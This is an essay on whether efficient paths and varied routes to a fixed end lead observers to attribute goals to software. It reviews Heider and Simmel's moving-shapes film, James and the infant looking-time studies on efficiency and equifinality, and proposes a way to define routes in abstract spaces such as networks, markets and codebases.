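# Do efficient paths and varied routes to a fixed end make people attribute goals to software?

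## What the two cues are and what an abstract space is

People attribute a goal when they treat an end state as the purpose of a behaviour and use it to predict later behaviour. They do this constantly with one another, but also with triangles and dots on a screen. For some eighty years, psychologists have used such shapes to find out which features of a movement lead people to attribute goals. Two of those features concern the path. Efficiency means taking the route to an end state that requires the least effort under the present constraints. Equifinality means reaching the same end state by different routes as circumstances change. Software can have both features without any visible movement. For example, a network program sends messages around a broken link, and a coding program that cannot change one file changes another. Whether observers respond to such a program as they respond to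 a triangle depends partly on what a "route" is when nothing moves through physical space.

### A film of moving shapes

The work with shapes goes back to a film about two and a half minutes long, described in Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc from cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate and moved them slightly between exposures. The only other figure was a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. The large triangle comes out of the rectangle and bumps the small one until the small one stands still. Meanwhile the disc goes inside, and the large triangle goes in after it. Later the small triangle and the disc circle the rectangle twice with the large triangle behind them. The two then leave the picture, and the large triangle hits the rectangle's walls until they break.

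Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. One used geometric terms almost throughout, though she also called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 of the women told a connected story.

Heider later wrote that he had planned the film with the small triangle and the disc as lovers or friends, and the large triangle as a bully who intrudes on them. In *Fritz Heider*, a biographical chapter, Malle and Ickes (2000) interpret the viewers as having understood a story that somebody had put there. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that people project minds onto anything that moves. The shapes also start and stop by themselves, collide, follow one another and go round corners in the same short film, so we cannot tell from the results how much of the effect came from efficient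 or varied routes.

### Fixed ends, varied means

Heider returned to the problem in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). As Malle and Ickes present the book, its analysis of action centers on the difference between personal causality, where someone causes something on purpose, and impersonal causality, where different surroundings produce different effects. An observer can tell the two apart by equifinality, which means that the end stays the same while the means vary. For example, a person who wants to be in a room will use the door, or the window if the door sticks. In *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007) trace this cue to Heider's book.

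The word "equifinality" needs some care, because purely physical things can meet a loose version of it. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who proposed general system theory, used it for equilibrium states that many pathways lead to. The psychology web page *Equifinality* illustrates his usage with a marble in a round-bottomed bowl. Dropped in from different angles, the marble rolls along different paths but settles at the same lowest point. If a small curved ridge of clay is pressed into the side of the bowl, however, the marble gets stuck behind it, because the way around begins uphill.

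William James drew the same contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), half a century before the film. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against it for ever instead of passing round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another way to her. James wrote that the filings' path is fixed and whether they reach the magnet depends on accident, whereas Romeo's end is fixed and his path can change indefinitely. He also compared air bubbles with a frog, both rising through water until they meet an upturned jar. The bubbles lodge under the glass, but the frog explores, swims back down, away from the air, and comes up outside the rim.

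James also remarked that when nothing is in the way, Romeo approaches Juliet in as straight a line as the filings approach the magnet. So an efficient path does not by itself distinguish a lover from a piece of iron. Neither does reaching the same end from many starting points, since the marble does that too. The telling observation is a change of route after something blocks the old one, which is why nearly every experiment on the subject includes obstacles.

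### Action, goal state and constraints

The principle of rational action connects the two cues, efficiency and equifinality. As Biro and colleagues state it, a goal state explains an action if the action appears to be the most efficient one available for reaching that state within the constraints of reality. An observer can apply the principle only by considering the action, the goal state and the constraints together.

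Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, illustrates this with a bottle of wine. Pulling the cork makes sense as a means of getting at the wine, but only if there is wine in the bottle. Nobody would expect the same movement if the bottle were empty or all the glasses were already full. Csibra calls interpreting behaviour this way the teleological stance. It involves an action, a goal state and constraints, but not beliefs or desires. An observer can predict the next action from the goal and the constraints, or infer the goal from the action and the constraints, even if she never sees it achieved. If she sees an odd detour and knows where it ended, she can infer a hidden obstacle.

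Anything that takes the most efficient route to one end state each time its constraints change will also show equifinality, meaning that it reaches the same end by varied routes. But something can also reach the same end by several wasteful routes, so an experiment on one cue is not automatically evidence about the other. Much of the evidence for the efficiency principle comes from infants who watched a circle jump over a barrier. Researchers working with adults have since turned the principle into a probability model of which goal best explains a path.

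The principle requires the observer to know the constraints, a weakness that matters a good deal for software. Someone who sees a detour but not the wall it goes around sees only a wasteful path. A program's log typically records what the program did, but much less about what it could not have done.

### Three families of cue

Biro and colleagues sort the cues that might prompt people to attribute goals into three families. The first is human features, such as eyes, a face, hands and the characteristic movements of a human body, which mark a thing as human. The second is self-propulsion, movement that starts or changes without visible outside force, which marks a thing as an agent. The third is behaviour adjusted to context, which includes efficiency, equifinality (reaching the same end by different routes) and consistent adjustment to changes in the surroundings. This third family marks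 the action as goal-directed, whatever kind of thing performs it.

Self-propulsion is a powerful cue. In *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of research on animations like Heider and Simmel's, Torabian and Grossman (2023) describe how a lone shape that speeds up or turns without contact looks alive, as though it had a hidden store of energy. Heider and Simmel had already noticed that when a shape and the door moved together, viewers always saw the shape moving the door. They attributed this to the rest of the film, in which the shapes move by themselves and the door does not. But self-propulsion differs from adjustment to context. Irregular, unpredictable movement suggests an agent, whereas goal-directed movement becomes predictable once the observer knows the goal, so a thing could look alive without seeming to have a goal.

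Psychologists disagree about which cue depends on which. Biro and colleagues describe a "human first" position, which they find in the work of Meltzoff and Moore and of Woodward. It holds that infants attribute goals only to things they have already recognised as human. The "agent first" position, which Leslie, Premack and others hold in different versions, is that infants use the context cues only after they have recognised that a thing moves by itself. Biro and colleagues argue for a third position, that infants can apply the principle of rational action to anything without first recognising it as human or self-moving. Infants then learn only gradually that humans, self-moving things and goal-directed actions tend to go together.

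A disembodied system, meaning software that observers know only through outputs, logs or measurements, usually shows only behaviour adjusted to context, though there are partial exceptions. A chat program that writes "I" has a slightly human feature, and a job that starts at three in the morning without anyone's command has something like self-propulsion. If a human-first or agent-first account held for adults, people should seldom attribute goals to a bare process in a log, however efficiently it got around obstacles. If people don't first need to see something as human or as an agent, they could readily attribute goals to such a process. These predictions still need testing, because the theories were about babies, and adults know much more about what software is.

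### Routes without places

Testing this in software requires defining a detour without reference to physical space. Psychology has a partial precedent. Malle and Ickes write that Heider's friend Kurt Lewin explained action as locomotion through a "life space", a person's situation as that person represents it, and took his concepts from topology. Lewin's space is defined from the actor's point of view, but a simpler notion is enough for judging software from outside.

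An abstract space is a set of states with permitted moves between them and a weight for each move. A route is a chain of moves from one state to another. A route through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ has length w(s₀, s₁) + w(s₁, s₂) + … + w(sₙ₋₁, sₙ), where w is the weight of a single move. An obstacle is a move that has become impossible or whose weight has increased.

| Setting | State | Move | Cost | Obstacle |
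|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | which machine holds a message | passing the message over one link | delay | a dead or congested link |
| Market | the current prices of all sellers | one seller's price change | profit lost on the way | a rival's undercutting, or a price cap |
| Codebase | the contents of all the files | an edit or a command | time and computing | a refused permission |

Suppose a network has four machines, A, B, C and D. The link from A to B has a weight of 1, B to D has 1, A to C has 2 and C to D has 3, and each link works in both directions. The shortest route from A to D runs through B and has a total weight of 2. If the link from B to D fails, the shortest route runs through C and has a total weight of 5. A program that always sends its messages through C is wasteful before the failure and efficient after it, although its behaviour hasn't changed. A message that has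 already reached B when the link fails must first go back to A, much as James's frog had to swim down, and its route from B to D has a total weight of 6.

The shortest route can have more steps than a longer one. If a seller loses less by raising a price in four small moves than in one large one, the four moves are the shorter route.

Under this definition, an observer can make any path the shortest by choosing the weights of the moves after seeing it, since she can give an enormous weight to every move the system did not make. On a screen, nobody notices this problem because the weights are distances, which everyone can see. In a network, a market or a codebase, a claim of efficiency means something only if the weights come from an independent source, such as measured delay or money lost. Two observers who have different weights in mind may disagree in good faith about whether a program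 took a detour.

### Whether, which, and whether rightly

Suppose an engineer watches a program reroute its traffic and says it is "trying to reach the server". We can ask whether she is attributing a goal to the program or only using a handy phrase, which goal she is attributing, and whether she is right. Evidence on one of these questions is often poor evidence on the others.

For the first, her words are weak evidence, and her predictions are better. If she treats reaching the server as the purpose of the behaviour, she should also expect the program to find yet another way when the next link fails.

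Heider and Simmel's results show that viewers can agree that moving shapes have goals but disagree about which goals they have. They played the film backwards to another 44 women and told them to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. All but two did so, but their stories varied widely. When the film ran forwards, nearly everyone saw the large triangle chase the other two shapes round the house. Of the nine viewers of the reversed film who clearly said who was behind the movement in that scene, four saw the two smaller shapes chasing the large triangle and five saw the large triangle leading them. Even in the forward version, most viewers who explained why the disc entered the house said it was hiding, but two said the large triangle shoved it in. Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers cannot identify a motive from the movement itself and instead infer it from what happens before,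 after and around the movement.

Heider and Simmel deliberately set aside the question of whether the viewers were right. The shapes were cardboard and had no wants, but Heider did have a story in mind. A viewer could therefore follow the story correctly and still be wrong to think that the triangle itself wanted something.

Whether software has a goal depends on what having a goal means. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), describes treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. If these predictions are reliable across many circumstances, then for Dennett the system has those beliefs and goals, and no further fact about its inner workings is needed. The teleological stance involves a smaller claim, about goals and constraints only.

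The rival view is that a goal must be represented inside the system and help to produce its behaviour. James leaned this way. He wrote that in intelligent agents the idea of an end not yet reached works together with the conditions to determine what the agent does, and he allowed that many useful performances, such as digestion or plant growth, might come from blind mechanism. The hard case in his day was a headless frog. When acid is put on its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot; if that foot is amputated, it will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes inferred that the frog's movements had a purpose. James reported their argument but declined to say whether they had done justice to the facts. On Dennett's test, the frog's predictable wiping would count in favour of a goal, but on the rival view someone would still have to find the end represented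 in the spinal cord, which nobody could do in 1890. With a program, people can at least inspect the code, though in a large neural network it is far from obvious what to look for.

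## Infants watching a circle jump over a barrier

Infants under a year old have no stock phrases or opinions about computers, so what they expect of a moving shape can't be just a manner of speaking, as the engineer's description of her rerouted traffic might be. Infants also can't answer questions, so most of what psychologists know about efficiency as a cue to goals in infancy comes from how long babies look at a screen.

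### The looking-time method

In the looking-time method, researchers infer what infants expected from how long they look at each test event. The experimenter first shows one event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. Then the infant sees two test events that differ from the first in different ways. If infants look longer at one of them, researchers conclude that it fitted less well with how the infants had understood the first event.

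Biro and colleagues describe the routine in detail. The infant sits on a parent's lap in a darkened room, a little over a metre from a small monitor. The animation repeats until the infant looks away for more than two seconds, and that makes one trial. If tᵢ is the looking time on trial i, habituation is complete after trial n when

tₙ₋₂ + tₙ₋₁ + tₙ < ½ (t₁ + t₂ + t₃).

The last three looks had to total less than half the length of the first three, so this took at least six trials. During the test, the parents closed their eyes so they could not influence the child, and the experimenter who timed the looks did not know the order of the test events.

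Looking time is a crude measure of surprise, because an infant may also look longer at an event that is new or more fun to watch. The method works only if the experiment is designed to tell these reasons apart.

### A jump that is no longer needed

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants an animation of a small circle and a large circle with an upright rectangle between them. The circles swelled and shrank in turn, as if responding to each other. Then the small circle jumped over the rectangle and stopped against the large circle. Adults usually think the small circle jumped to reach the large one.

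After habituation, the rectangle disappeared. In one test event, the small circle still jumped, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump. This is what we would expect if they had taken contact with the large circle as the goal, because the jump was no longer an efficient way to reach it. If they had learned only what the movement looked like, they should have looked longer at the straight path, which was new.

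Babies might simply enjoy jumps, so a control group saw the same two test events after a slightly different beginning. In that beginning, the small circle jumped even though the rectangle stood behind it and blocked nothing. These infants looked about equally long at the jump and the straight-line movement.

The argument depends mainly on this control. Both groups saw the same circles start by themselves, swell and shrink, and end up touching after the same jump. The difference was whether the jump was necessary. The control also counts against the idea that the control infants took jumping to be the circle's goal, since the straight line should then have surprised them.

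The ability seems to appear during the first year. In the first experiment in *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999), nine-month-olds applied the principle of rational action but six-month-olds did not. *Teleological understanding of actions*, a later chapter by Csibra and Gergely, puts the age at six months or earlier, partly because of studies with boxes that varied their route.

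### An object from off the screen

The small circle in the 1995 study moved by itself, which is an agency cue, a sign that something is an agent. Perhaps infants consider efficiency only after such a cue leads them to see the object as an agent. Csibra and colleagues tested this by hiding the start of the movement. The object flew in from off screen, so the infants never saw what had set it going, and it followed a smooth arc like that of a thrown ball. It just cleared a block in the middle and landed beside a motionless target. The height of the arc changed from trial to trial to match the height of the block, and only this fit between path and barrier suggested a goal.

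When the barrier was gone, both nine- and 12-month-olds looked longer at the original curved path than at a straight path to the same spot. Another experiment ruled out the possibility that the infants had seen agent-like properties in one object and transferred them to another.

In the control condition, the height of the circle's jump still varied with the block, but the block hung in the air and left a straight path open beneath it. Biro and colleagues report that infants who saw this had no expectation about what the circle would do next. The circle adjusted its path to its surroundings as reliably as before, but the adjustments no longer made its route more efficient. So a regular response to changing circumstances did not lead the infants to attribute a goal unless the response was also efficient.

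### A circle knocked into motion

Infants might still attribute goals only to objects they believe move by themselves. These infants had not seen the object start by itself, but they had not seen anything push it either, and they might assume that any object moves by itself until they learn otherwise. If so, they should not attribute a goal to the object when they see something else set it moving.

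In the first experiment by Biro and colleagues, infants watched a yellow circle roll in from the left and hit a small red circle, which immediately flew over a column and landed beside a large blue circle. The column was short, medium or tall, and the red circle always just cleared it. Then the column disappeared, and the yellow circle knocked the red one to the blue circle, either along the earlier medium-height arc or in a straight line.

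The experiment included 42 infants aged 12 months. The researchers excluded seven others for fussiness and three for looking too briefly. The infants habituated quickly, in 6.48 trials on average. They looked significantly longer at the old arc than at the straight path (F(1,40) = 4.61, p < 0.05). They still expected the efficient route even though they had seen the push.

The statistical margin is thin, since an F of about 4.08 marks the 5 per cent threshold for a sample of this size. The experiment also had no control group of its own to rule out a purely mechanical explanation, that infants expect an object struck from the side to move sideways and so find an arc over empty space odd. The controls in the earlier studies make a general liking for arcs unlikely, but those studies showed no collision. The second experiment provides the best check on the mechanical explanation, because some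 infants in it saw a struck object rise over nothing and did not look longer at it than at anything else.

### A straight path and three possible endings

The second experiment tested whether self-propulsion matters when the path doesn't show whether the circle has a goal. During habituation, the red circle went straight to the blue one with nothing in between. That is the most efficient route if its goal is to reach the blue circle, but a pushed object would roll the same way. James's Romeo and iron filings also both move in a straight line when nothing blocks them.

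The researchers tested 83 infants aged 12 months in two groups. In one group the red circle moved the instant the yellow one touched it, so the yellow circle seemed to have pushed it. In the other group the red circle moved half a second after the touch, as if by itself. Each infant then saw three test events. In two, a column now stood in the way, and the red circle jumped over it in one and bumped into it in the other. In the third, the red circle jumped through the same arc with no column there.

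| Test event | Prediction if the goal is to reach the blue circle | Prediction if a push explains the movement | Infants who saw an immediate start | Infants who saw a delayed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps over the column | short looks | long looks | no significant difference | shorter looks |
| Bumps into the column | long looks | short looks | no significant difference | shorter looks |
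| Hops over empty space | long looks | long looks | no significant difference | longest looks |

Neither group matched either set of predictions. The two groups differed (F(2,142) = 3.60, p < 0.05), so the half-second pause had some effect. But the infants who had seen an immediate push did not look longer when the pushed circle leapt over the column. Many researchers had assumed that infants try a physical explanation first and turn to goals only if that fails. Biro and colleagues take the result as evidence against that assumption, though failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the infants had no expectation.

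The infants who had seen the delayed start looked longer at the hop than at the jump (p < 0.02) or the bump (p < 0.007), and about equally long at the jump and the bump. The researchers had predicted that these infants would accept the jump and be surprised by the bump. In an explanation they call post hoc, they suggest that the straight path was consistent with two goals, since the red circle could have been going to the blue circle or getting away from the yellow circle that had just come up and touched it. Jumping over the column fits the goal of reaching the blue circle, while bumping into it fits the goal of getting away because the red circle still moves away from the yellow one.

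They then asked whether each infant had committed to one of these goals. If some infants had chosen "reach blue" and others "escape yellow", an infant surprised by the jump should not have been surprised by the bump, and vice versa. For each infant they calculated two differences in looking time, hop minus jump and hop minus bump. The two differences had a correlation of 0.825, and they concluded from this that the infants had not committed to either goal.

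This number looks stronger than it is, because H occurs in both differences. If the three looking times were unrelated to one another, the expected correlation would be

Var(H) / √[(Var(H) + Var(J)) (Var(H) + Var(B))],

which is 0.5 when all three vary equally, and more when the hop times vary most. Some of the 0.825 is therefore arithmetic. The order of the test events also mattered. Infants looked significantly longer at the hop in only two of the six orders.

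The claim that self-propulsion made the infants more likely to see a goal has a deeper problem. The hop over empty space fits neither a goal nor a push, so a long look at it doesn't show which of the two the infants had in mind. Comparing the jump with the bump could show this, but the infants responded no differently to the two. The experiment supports only the conclusion that 12-month-olds treat a thing differently when it seems to start moving by itself. The further conclusion that they treat it as having a goal depends on the explanation the researchers thought of afterwards.

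### Humans first, agents first, or neither

The three positions on what infants must recognise before they attribute a goal make different predictions about these animations.

A strict human-first position is hard to reconcile with these results, since circles have no face or hands. Among its defenders, Meltzoff and Moore hold that infants from birth match the human actions they see to their own experience and project goals accordingly. Woodward holds that infants gradually learn which human actions have goals, partly by acting themselves. In her experiments, infants linked a grasping hand to its target but did not do the same for a rod. A defender could reply that 12-month-olds have watched people step over things all their lives and recognise the pattern when a circle does something similar. Csibra considers and rejects this kind of explanation for animations in general, but experiments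 on one-year-olds can't exclude it.

Even so, infants seem to apply the test of efficiency to human actions too. Csibra describes an experiment by Woodward and Sommerville in which a hand touched one of two transparent boxes, opened it and took out a toy. The researchers then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand went to the same box as before than when it went to the box that now held the same toy. In another condition, the toys had been in front of the boxes, so opening a box didn't help the person get a toy. Infants in that condition had no clear expectation about which box the hand would touch, although the hand was human in both conditions.

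Researchers who think infants must identify an agent before attributing a goal to it disagree about the role of self-propulsion. Premack holds that seeing self-propulsion is enough to make infants treat a thing as intentional. Leslie holds that it marks a thing as a mechanical agent with its own renewable source of energy, and that a second system then works out what the agent is doing. The 1995 control group is a problem for Premack's claim, because those infants saw a self-moving circle and showed no sign of attributing a goal to it. The results with the object from off the screen and the circle knocked into motion count against the claim that infants need to see self-propulsion first.

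The evidence does not rule out a weaker version of the claim. Infants may have inferred that the struck circle was an agent from its efficient path, because it kept clearing columns of different heights, which an ordinary struck ball does not do. The experiments show which cues infants can do without, but they provide much less evidence about which concepts infants end up with.

Biro and colleagues' own view, that none of the categories comes first, fits the pattern best. If infants attribute a goal when the principle of rational action explains a movement, they should attribute one to the flying object and the struck circle, but not to a circle that jumps over nothing. An observer can also use the principle to infer a missing goal or obstacle, which would be hard to do from a list of cues. Csibra reviews experiments in which 12-month-olds made such inferences.

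In one experiment, a big ball chased a small ball. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers, the big ball went around, and both left the screen before the big ball could catch the small one. When the gap was then made wide enough for both, infants looked longer if the big ball still went around. Other infants saw a test event in which the small ball stopped, and they looked longer if the big ball went past it than if the big ball stopped beside it. Wagner and Carey replicated the result in a different laboratory. In another experiment, a screen hid the ground beneath a ball's jump. When the screen was removed, infants looked longer if it revealed empty ground than if it revealed an obstacle. They were presumably surprised that the jump had been pointless, since empty ground breaks no law of physics.

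To explain the half-second pause, Biro and colleagues have to add that infants connect self-propulsion with goals probabilistically, and they leave open whether this link is inborn or learned. Their claim that the principle *initially* works without regard to humans or agents is also about the start of development, but the infants who saw the collisions were a year old and had already seen many people, pets and rolling balls.

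### Goals without beliefs

The title of the 1995 paper borrowed Dennett's term "intentional stance", which involves beliefs as well as goals. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted that the infants had attributed a goal but objected that the experiment did not show that they had also attributed beliefs. A thing can turn left when its target does without believing anything about left turns, and they thought most adjustments of this kind follow directly from perceiving that conditions have changed. They argued that taking the shortest path is a sign of motor competence, the ability to move appropriately, and that rationality is a matter for adults.

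Premack and Premack also asked which kinds of movement would lead an infant to attribute a goal. For example, the circle might clear the barrier but jump higher than it has to, or turn two somersaults on the way over. A little man might walk to his target backwards, or clean his glasses as he goes and not look where he is going. They knew of no theory that could predict in which of these cases an infant would see a goal. They added that if only rational things can have goals, there can be no such thing as an irrational agent.

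In their reply, *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (1997) pointed out that the original paper had expressly declined to conclude that infants attribute beliefs, desires or intentions. They conceded that the name "intentional stance" was misleading and replaced it with "teleological stance". The barrier and the coming contact are states of the world as the infant sees it, so she need not suppose that the circle has either in mind. They answered the charge about irrational agents by saying that efficiency is a property of the action, not of whoever performs it. If George stumbles, we stop looking for a purpose in the stumble rather than decide that he is irrational.

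Gergely and Csibra also had the stronger argument about the control group. Premack and Premack's model relied on cues such as a steady direction and a target, which were the same whether or not the rectangle was in the way, so the model could not explain why the two groups behaved differently. Premack and Premack did say that things with goals make "appropriate" adjustments to change, but Gergely and Csibra argued that "appropriate" was then being used to mean "rational".

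The two sides disagreed less about beliefs than their tone suggests. A year later, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely admitted that they could not show that the infants had *not* attributed mental states. When beliefs match reality, an observer who considers beliefs makes the same predictions as one who considers only the barrier, so the jumping-circle experiment can't distinguish between them. Csibra and Gergely proposed an indirect test involving people with autism, who often have trouble working out what others believe. If teleological reasoning is independent of reasoning about beliefs, people with autism should still attribute goals to moving shapes. Csibra later cited studies in which they did so as readily as typical children.

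The richer reading persists in Beier and Carey (2013), which cites the 1995 study among the evidence that infants use goals, perceptions and even states of knowledge to make sense of what agents do. However, the looking times for the jump can establish at most that infants attributed a goal to the circle, a conclusion both sides accepted.

### What carries over to software

The infants did not need to see the circle move by itself to attribute a goal to it. This weakens one reason for doubting that people attribute goals to a process they see only in a log, at least to the extent that adults still attribute goals the way one-year-olds do.

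Every infant saw an object travel along a path, and in the main experiments the barrier was also in plain view, so the infants could judge the effort a route required by looking at it. In their later chapter, Csibra and Gergely suggest that infants who know little about how a body works estimate effort from the length of the path, the solidity of whatever is in the way and the number of steps. These estimates can be wrong, and infants sometimes expect a person to do something physically impossible because it looks like the most efficient option. Only the number of steps is easy to apply to a network or a market, and even there a route with more steps doesn't necessarily take more effort.

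A program running under ordinary conditions also resembles the red circle in the second experiment, which went straight to the blue circle with nothing in between. A message's usual route over working links is consistent with a goal of reaching the server, several other goals, or no goal. The infants who attributed a goal to the struck circle had first seen it jump over columns of three different heights.

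Adults may also think of a program as a tool. Csibra and Gergely note that people reason teleologically about tools too, and expect a tool to achieve its effect better than the alternatives would. They wrote that nobody yet knew whether people use the same mental process to interpret actions. Someone who agrees that a routing program is "for" delivering messages may therefore mean only that its designers built it for that, just as a corkscrew is made for opening bottles.

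The infants had to infer only one missing part of the scene. They inferred a hidden barrier when they could see the jump and where it ended, and they inferred the unseen end of a chase when they could see the barriers and the detour. Someone reading a log often sees neither the obstacle nor the end state and has to infer both, and many different pairs of obstacles and end states will make the same moves look efficient.

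## Infants watching boxes and rods reach a target by different routes

The struck circle took an efficient path over columns of three different heights, but its path also varied while its landing place stayed the same. To learn what the variation contributed, an experimenter has to remove it and keep the path efficient. Two studies of infants aged six and a half months, published three years apart, come close to doing this.

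Kamewari and colleagues (2005) had infants watch a person, a humanoid robot or a box make a detour to a target. The infants seemed to attribute a goal to the person and the robot, but not to the box. This suggested that young infants attribute goals only to people and things shaped like people, as the human-first position would predict. Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, tested whether infants would attribute a goal to a box if it slightly varied its approach while remaining efficient. According to *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* (Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai, 2026), the box reached an object by either one or two routes around an obstacle. Csibra then removed the obstacle, and the box either repeated its detour or went straight to the object.

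Infants who had seen the box pass sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right did attribute a goal to it. Csibra concluded that variability is the single most important behavioural cue for identifying a goal-directed agent. That may be too strong as a general claim, since the 12-month-olds in 1995 attributed a goal to the jumping circle without seeing it vary its route. But infants half that age seem to have needed to see the second route.

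### Two toys that swap places

Much of the other evidence comes from a test that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. A hand repeatedly reaches onto a stage and grasps one of two toys, a bear or a ball, until the infant loses interest. The experimenter then swaps the toys behind a screen. In the test events, the hand either takes a new path to the same toy or follows the old path to the other toy. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand followed the old path to the other toy, which suggests that they had taken the first toy as the goal. If they had learned only the movement, the old path should have surprised them less.

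Woodward also ran the test with a rod, a mechanical claw or a flat board in place of the hand, and with unfamiliar gestures such as dropping the back of the hand onto the toy. Biro and colleagues report that infants in these conditions looked equally long at the two events, or longer at the old toy in its new place. Woodward took these results as support for her human-first view.

Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, noticed that Woodward's displays showed no effect on the toy after the hand or claw touched it, and no variation in the approach. They compared the identical approaches to drops from a dripping tap. The drops fill the sink, but nobody thinks that is their goal, because every drop does the same thing.

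When they gave the back-of-the-hand gesture a visible effect, by having the hand move the toy somewhere else, even six-month-olds attributed a goal to it. But when Jovanovic and colleagues had the claw carry the toy to a new place, six-month-olds still showed no sign of attributing a goal. Király and colleagues' explanation is that infants have already seen hands adapt their movements to all sorts of situations, but have seen this claw do only one thing. The explanation is plausible but rather convenient, because it counts variation that the infants never saw in the experiment as a cue.

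They also give a deflationary account of Woodward's original result. Hands usually carry away what they grasp, so the infants may have expected the bear to appear somewhere else. Seeing the hand hold the bear in its new place would then match that expectation, even though the infants had not seen the hand move it there.

Biro and Leslie (2007) tested the missing cue with a wooden rod and infants aged six to 12 months. According to a summary by Biro and colleagues, the older infants attributed a goal to the rod if it moved by itself and had a visible effect on the toy. The youngest did so only when the rod also varied its approach to the toy. In another experiment, varied movements led infants to attribute a goal to a hand that poked a toy, which is also an unfamiliar action.

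So six-month-olds needed variation in addition to the other two cues. We can't tell from this result whether variation alone would have been enough. Biro and Leslie suggest that infants begin with an inborn sensitivity to simple cues and build on it by learning. If so, older infants might need fewer cues because they have learned which ones usually occur together.

### A goal or a preference

Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, gave Woodward's test to five-month-olds using a box that appeared to move by itself. The infants attributed a goal to the box, although it had no human features and no obstacle to get around. This result is hard to reconcile with the human-first position, and it also suggests that infants don't need to see varied routes to attribute a goal.

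But the effect disappeared in a control condition in which the box had only one object to approach until a second arrived just before the test. The infants then looked about equally long whichever object the box went to. Later studies found the same with infants aged 3.5 to 12.5 months, and with both human and non-human agents. This is puzzling because repeatedly approaching the only object present looks like a clear case of having a goal.

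Luo and Baillargeon proposed that the infants had attributed a goal to the box but did not know its preferences. The box had approached a cone when there was nothing else to approach. When a cylinder was added, the infants could not tell which object the box would prefer, so neither choice surprised them. On this reading, infants pass the two-object test because they have seen the box choose one object over another.

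Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, objected that such a goal attribution would be nearly useless. Someone who sees one person chasing another should expect the chase to continue when the two run into a crowd, without first learning the chaser's preferences among the people in it. They proposed that the infants in the one-object condition had never attributed a goal. A straight approach to a lone object shows neither a choice between objects nor an adjustment to an obstacle. If so, an efficient detour should restore the effect, even though it gives infants no information about preferences.

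They tested this with nine-month-olds, 16 in each of three groups. Four times, a red block entered from the top of the screen and made a detour to a single object. The width of the detour varied. Then the object appeared on the other side of the screen, with a new object in its old place. For one group, a brick wall blocked the direct path, and its width varied to match the detour. A second group saw the same movements with no wall. A third group saw the same movements with a wall too short to require such a wide detour. Average looking times at the test events were as follows.

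| What the infants had seen | Block goes to the new object | Block goes to the old object in its new place | Infants who looked longer at the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall that made the detour necessary | 10.76 s | 7.38 s | 12 of 16 |
| No wall | 5.10 s | 5.99 s | 7 of 16 |
| Short wall, detour wider than necessary | 7.55 s | 9.72 s | 8 of 16 |

Only the infants who had seen a necessary detour looked significantly longer when the block went to the new object (p = 0.029), though they had no more information about the block's preferences than the other infants did. Hernik and Southgate concluded that a lack of information about preferences does not stop infants from using a goal they have already attributed. They suggested that the important cue in Woodward's two-toy test is selectivity (the hand goes to one object and leaves the other alone) rather than repetition.

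The statistical evidence is modest. The contrasts with the two control groups reached p = 0.038 and p = 0.048, and the researchers excluded 19 infants from the first experiment, leaving 32. The short-wall group matters most for the argument because it rules out the possibility that infants saw the wall as a second object that the block had rejected.

A defender of the preference account could reply that infants who see a block take a detour when it has to might think it strongly wants the object, and could therefore expect it to ignore a new object. The control groups don't rule this out, because an unnecessary detour doesn't show how much effort the block would make to reach the object. Even on this account, though, the infants would have learned about the preference from an efficient path, without seeing the block choose between objects.

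### What a second route adds

All three groups in that experiment saw the block's path vary. Hernik and Southgate had included the variation because earlier studies suggested that infants need it when the agent isn't human. But the two control groups saw exactly the same variation and showed no sign of attributing a goal. Csibra's experiment did the reverse, keeping the detour efficient and changing whether it varied. Together with the jumping circle, the results look like this:

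| | Same path every time | Path varies |
|---|---|---|
| Detour is necessary | Goal attributed at 12 months (circle), but not at six and a half (box) | Goal attributed at six and a half months (box) and nine months (block) |
| Detour is unnecessary | No sign of a goal at 12 months (circle) | No sign of a goal at nine months (block) |

For the youngest infants, then, an efficient path needed variation, and at nine months variation without efficiency achieved nothing.

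A second route helps distinguish a goal from a fixed movement. Suppose a box reaches the same target six times. If it can make only one fixed movement, it passes the obstacle on the same side every time. If it has a goal and both sides are equally good, it might pick a side at random but always reach the target. If it moves aimlessly, it might also pick a side at random, but end up equally often at each of four places.

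Suppose the box passes three times on the left and three times on the right, in some particular order. A single fixed movement can't produce this varied path. The probability is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 for the box with a goal and (1/2)⁶ × (1/4)⁶ = 1/262,144 for the aimless box, so the constant end counts against aimlessness. If the box passes on the left all six times, the probability is still 1/64 for the box with a goal, but it is 1/2 for a fixed movement that could equally well have been to the right, which makes the observations 32 times more probable under the fixed movement.

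Infants don't have to calculate anything like this, and the numbers depend on the assumption that a thing with a goal has no habits. As long as the obstacle stayed in place, a box that sought the target but always turned left would look exactly like a box with a fixed movement.

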